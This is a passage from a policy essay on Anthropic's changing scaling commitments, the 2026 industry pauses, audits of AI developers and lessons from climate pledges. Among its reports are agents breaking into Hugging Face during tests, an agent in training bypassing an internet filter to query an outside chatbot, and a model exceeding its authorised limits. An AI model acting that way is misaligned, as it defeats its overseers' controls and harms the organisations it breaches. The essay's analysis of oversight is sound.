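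Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and whenever effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger with a sixfold margin before the danger point, so that a model could not pass that point between tests. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards catastrophe.

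In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, the company described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It then changed the policy several times:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. Tests move to every six months, and the sixfold margin goes. |
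| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for each level before it reaches the level below. |
| May 2025 | The third level's security rules no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders. |
| February 2026 | The general promise to pause goes. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause in other situations. |

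Anthropic had also softened the wording between the first version and the last one before the rewrite. By May 2025, if a model needed third-level safeguards that were not ready, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which leaves more room for judgement than a promise to stop.

Some of the changes loosened rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area around the sixfold margin. The new version allowed more time and dropped the margin. The lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them itself, unlike most companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets.

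### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

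The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped governments would respond as models crossed the thresholds, but they had moved slowly. The third was that no company could meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". The company could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

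The rewritten policy adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument is plausible, but Anthropic's competitors were also advancing quickly in 2023, when it made the promise, and it knew then that others might not follow. The first reason is the most persuasive because Anthropic had since learned how hard the thresholds were to judge.

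On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic changed the rule just as it was about to matter, though it was not simply avoiding the work, since it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

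### How analysts and critics responded

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, analyses the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They viewed the new version negatively at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a dangerous model without its pledge to pause, because the pledge made such a release more damaging to its reputation. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

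However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, because a company that must pause when it declares that a threshold has been crossed has a reason not to declare it. They conclude that admitting the constraints is better than retaining a promise the company would not honour, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Williams and Freund also report that some critics accuse Anthropic of letting people believe the promise was more binding than it was, while others think the promise was stronger than the company now suggests. The 2023 text supports the second view. Its exception covered only an extreme emergency, and Anthropic added the broad exception for careless competitors a year later. Anyone who relied on the original wording had good reason to think Anthropic would stop.

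Anthropic did not clearly break the promise, because it says it changed the policy before reaching the levels whose requirements would have been hardest to meet. As BP did with its pledge to cut output, Anthropic withdrew a precise commitment before it came due. The rewrite is also in tension with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to build models whose risks it could not contain, although the Seoul text allows companies to make changes if they explain them, and Anthropic explained this one.

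By Anthropic's own account, the old policy also led it to do things it might otherwise have put off. The company says it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with the policy. It switched on its third-level safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. The filters exist, and the date is public.

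### What the policy now promises

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it can match them.

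"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Otherwise, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which is not a commitment that outsiders could check. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

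Anthropic's more precise promises now concern what it will publish. It must issue a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and disclose where it has redacted the public one. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of them. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, asks for a review. Anthropic says it is working towards wider review.

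### The pauses of August and September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work that summer, after Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

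Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training of its top AI models again in September. An agent in training had got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

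On either account, Anthropic paused after incidents had occurred. Its policy requires a delay in only two situations, both involving much more capable models, so the company seems to have paused without being obliged to. That supports its claim that it can act responsibly without a binding promise. But the pause is weak reassurance because it followed a break-in, whereas the 2023 policy was designed to stop training before any harm occurred.

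In one case, a written threshold contributed to tighter access and a short delay. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, and on 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. The Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month earlier, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for the pause. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted.

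OpenAI also shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is closer to how a safety framework should work, since the problem was found in testing before customers had the model. But a company would also have commercial reasons to hold back a product that exceeds its instructions, especially after the summer's publicised break-ins.

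### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new voluntary agreement with President Trump. It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

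These terms are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company either has an outside auditor or does not. They are less specific about safety than Anthropic's original policy, which set out the test results that would stop training. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors may see and publish, and on what a company must do after a bad result. If companies write their own controls, an auditor could confirm that a company follows them without judging whether they are strict enough.

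## Lessons researchers draw from climate pledges for AI

AI companies that promise to let in outside auditors are offering something climate campaigners have long demanded of polluters. Several writers have noticed such parallels, mostly in commentary, and they usually compare AI with climate treaties, summits and protest movements. Very little of their work uses the research on whether companies met their climate targets.

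### Who has made the comparison

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, proposed that word, modeled on "greenwashing", for misleading claims to care about AI safety. The post opens with the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve it owns and many millions on advertisements about it. The AI example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The author had not spoken to anyone there, so the example illustrates the term but is weak evidence about the company. A commenter remembered people in AI ethics using the term in 2018.

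The author also conceded that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, even if the hotel only wants a smaller water bill. A safety team that a company sets up for publicity might still find real problems.

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) compares greenwashing with "AI washing", which mostly means exaggerating what a company's AI can do. One row of the comparison pairs an AI ethics pledge that has no policy, board or audits behind it with a sustainability pledge that leaves a company's practices unchanged. The paper is conceptual and has no data on whether companies kept either kind of pledge. An illuminem opinion piece, *How private tech companies are capturing constitutional power while regulators sleep*, argues that transparency reports and bias audits can make unfair systems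 look legitimate.

*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the AI summits with the UN climate conferences. Governments began seeking binding climate commitments in 1995, several years before scientists firmly agreed that people were causing global warming. It still took 21 yearly conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and its core promises on emissions are not binding. Perlo concludes that governments should start drafting binding AI agreements now, while experts still disagree about the risks. Essays on AI safety forums draw a similar lesson about delay.

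Academic authors have also looked mainly at states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone depletion, which attracted poorer countries with money and technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes its climate lesson from the IPCC and favours policies that governments update as the science changes. Researchers have turned to other industries for lessons about company promises. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups have helped to improve safety.

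*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, draws most directly on the corporate climate record, but it relies on research about emissions reporting, not targets. Other AI researchers have proposed remedies that would address the weaknesses of climate pledges, but mostly without drawing on the climate record. The links drawn here between the climate and AI records are therefore inferences, except for the argument about reporting.

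### Terms that an outsider can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

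Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments, recommend that each commitment include its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also want commitments to fit a company's business. It makes little sense to ask a firm that mostly doesn't build models to strengthen its protection of model weights.

An AI company could replace "we will test our models before release" with "before we release any new model, an outside team will have four weeks' access to it, and we will publish the team's findings within 30 days". Like a good emissions target, the second pledge specifies a quantity, a scope, a date and a method. An outsider could check whether the company kept it without judging whether the model is safe.

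The climate record only partly supports this lesson. Companies with absolute and ambitious targets cut their emissions more, but perhaps only because they already planned to. BP and Anthropic both dropped precise promises. Precise promises reliably let outsiders see when a company retreats, but they may have no other effect.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate advocate, warns about numerical thresholds. The 1.5°C goal gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge, although the science describes many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The advocate suspects that AI has no single point at which it turns from safe to dangerous either, and Anthropic's trouble judging its own thresholds fits that suspicion. This is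 a reason to tie some promises to what a company does, such as testing and granting access, and not only to how dangerous a model is.

### A starting point and interim steps

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to show whether the commitments changed what they did. Emissions targets have a base year against which change can be measured, but AI commitments have no equivalent. If a company that pledges to test its models already tests each one for two weeks, and still does so a year later, it has kept its pledge without changing anything. Publishing its existing practices on the day it signs would let others see this.

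Interim targets are harder to copy, because most AI safety promises take effect when a model reaches some level of capability, not on a set date. A company can still start the work too late. If stronger security takes 18 months to build and the company expects a dangerous model in 24 months, it has to start within six months. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the model arrives in 12 months, and the security is six months late even if work began immediately.

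For AI, an interim step would be an earlier capability level at which the company must already have begun the next set of safeguards. Anthropic's first policy included something similar in its safety margins, which the company later removed. The climate evidence gives interim steps only modest support, because none of the studies of whether companies keep their pledges isolates the effect of these steps. Companies also postpone them, as large food companies did in 2025.

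### Reporting the result

Almost a third of the companies with 2020 emissions targets never reported the outcome. An AI company could also fail to report whether it kept a safety commitment, since companies had no duty to report on most of the White House commitments of 2023.

Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of the path that climate reporting followed. In their account, companies first reported in inconsistent formats, and researchers collected and measured what they published. The TCFD's 2017 recommendations then supplied a common framework, which standard-setters later built into mandatory international rules. AI has a voluntary reporting framework under the Hiroshima AI Process, but it focuses on companies that develop or deploy AI, and nobody verifies what they report.

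The study attempts the measuring stage for AI by searching 539 documents from a sample of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The sample leaves out unlisted developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which often write about misalignment. Companies that acknowledge a risk may also do little to manage it.

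As evidence for mandates, Saeri and colleagues cite research by Downar and others on the British rule that required listed companies to report emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, though other British policies may explain part of the cut if they tightened at the same time. The evidence for voluntary reporting is still weaker, since companies that supported the TCFD wrote slightly vaguer climate commitments than others.

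The British rule did not require companies to report on their targets, however, and many stopped mentioning them. A law requiring AI developers to publish test results could likewise let them stop mentioning their earlier commitments, unless it also required them to list those commitments and report what became of each.

### Checking results as well as plans

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) long judged companies' plans but not their results. An AI developer's safety framework can likewise be judged on whether it is strict enough and whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews of whether a developer follows its own framework, which is often unclear. Such a review would not test whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

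In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify what a developer claims and also judge its practices against outside standards, with secure access to confidential information. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods for the top two levels.

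They also want audits to cover how a company uses its models internally. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because it happened during an internal test, and an audit limited to released products would have missed the cause. They want findings to expire when circumstances change. A conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so SBTi's five-year cycle would be far too slow.

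Climate research offers some support for having outsiders check companies' results. Berg and colleagues found that emissions intensity fell at companies that paid for outside assurance, though this may be because companies already likely to reduce it were more likely to seek assurance.

AI auditors have a harder job, however. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. An auditor can more easily establish that a company ran the tests it promised and held a model back until they were finished than establish that the model is safe. That is a good reason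 for audits to start with compliance, as long as nobody presents a clean report as proof of safety.

### Who pays the checker

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which earns money from the companies it assesses, dropped several demanding proposals after companies objected. An AI auditor that depends on a few very large customers would be under more pressure to do the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic says they would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December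 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

Control over publication matters as much as payment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* later reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over full reports. It redacts confidential information,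 and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, the first embedded evaluation will come from a business partner that Anthropic pays and whose reports it can approve. The findings could still be honest, but outsiders would have little way to tell.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. One way to have developers fund audits without choosing the auditor is a levy on all large developers, which an independent body would spend on auditors. SBTi has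 no such arrangement, so experience with climate pledges does not show whether it would work.

### Objections to the comparison

AI safety has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A company that emits less one year than the last has improved by an agreed measure, but two careful researchers can disagree about whether a model became safer. This weakens any plan to rank developers by a single score. The lack of a unit matters less for promises about conduct, such as meeting deadlines, granting access and publishing information. Emissions figures are also less reliable than they look, since a company's reported cut can depend heavily on its accounting choices.

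Critics also argue that one careless AI developer can undo the work of all the others. If nine of ten equal polluters halve their emissions, the total falls by 45% even if the tenth changes nothing. But if nine of ten AI developers refuse to help with biological weapons and the tenth releases a model that will help, an attacker can simply use that model.

This objection is strong for misuse but weaker for accidents. If each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1%, it falls to about 1.9%, even if the tenth does nothing. But their risks may not be independent. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which companies that ignore safety gain an advantage and push the rest to follow. The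 Amazon Soy Moratorium, which covered about 90% of the buyers, is a better model for this problem than a single company's emissions target.

A promise to stop differs from a promise to reduce. A company that promised a 50% cut and achieved 40% has delivered most of what it promised, while a developer that promised to pause and kept training has delivered nothing. Pausing also sets a developer back all at once, just when rivals gain most from it. The soy moratorium shows that companies can keep a promise to stop for many years, but the traders could buy other soy, and they all stopped together. A developer that pauses alone has no substitute for the model it gives up. Joint promises, however, can look like collusion. Brazil's competition authority pursued the soy traders on that ground, and AI companies that agreed to pause together could face the same accusation.

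AI commitments seem easier to monitor than climate pledges because fewer companies are involved. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies. One research group could follow every signatory of the Seoul commitments, whereas SBTi has thousands of participants and journalists missed nearly all the failed 2020 targets. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, lists more diverse actors as one reason AI is harder to govern than climate. Both can be right, since few companies build the most capable models but many people use them. Even a few companies are easy to monitor only if they give outsiders access, and their number may grow.

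The climate advocate also points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI's potential benefits make restraint harder to argue for, and a company can justify breaking a safety promise by saying that doing so will help medicine.

### Whether loose promises lead to law

Defenders of vague commitments say they lead to firmer ones. Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, cites aviation, where airlines adopted voluntary standards that later formed the basis of federal rules. Companies work out what is practical, the practice spreads, and lawmakers can then require it of everyone. Courts may act sooner, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A common voluntary safeguard can therefore become the standard a court applies to a developer accused of negligence.

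In some places, climate pledges have moved from what Esty and de Arriba-Sellier call soft law to hard law. The EU, for example, now has binding rules on how companies advertise their future environmental performance. But this shift can stop or reverse. The Green Claims Directive has stalled, American regulators have been trying to rescind their climate disclosure rule, and Mato Grosso used tax law to punish companies for promising more than the law required.

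Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, and Wildeford doubts that AI will have as long. He also notes that an industry usually learns from its disasters, which would not help if the first one were severe enough. Voluntary promises can also make laws seem unnecessary. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone.

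*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026), a paper on AI's environmental effects, suggests that even commitments made for publicity can give employees leverage to demand that the company act on them. Employees who use that leverage may risk their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.
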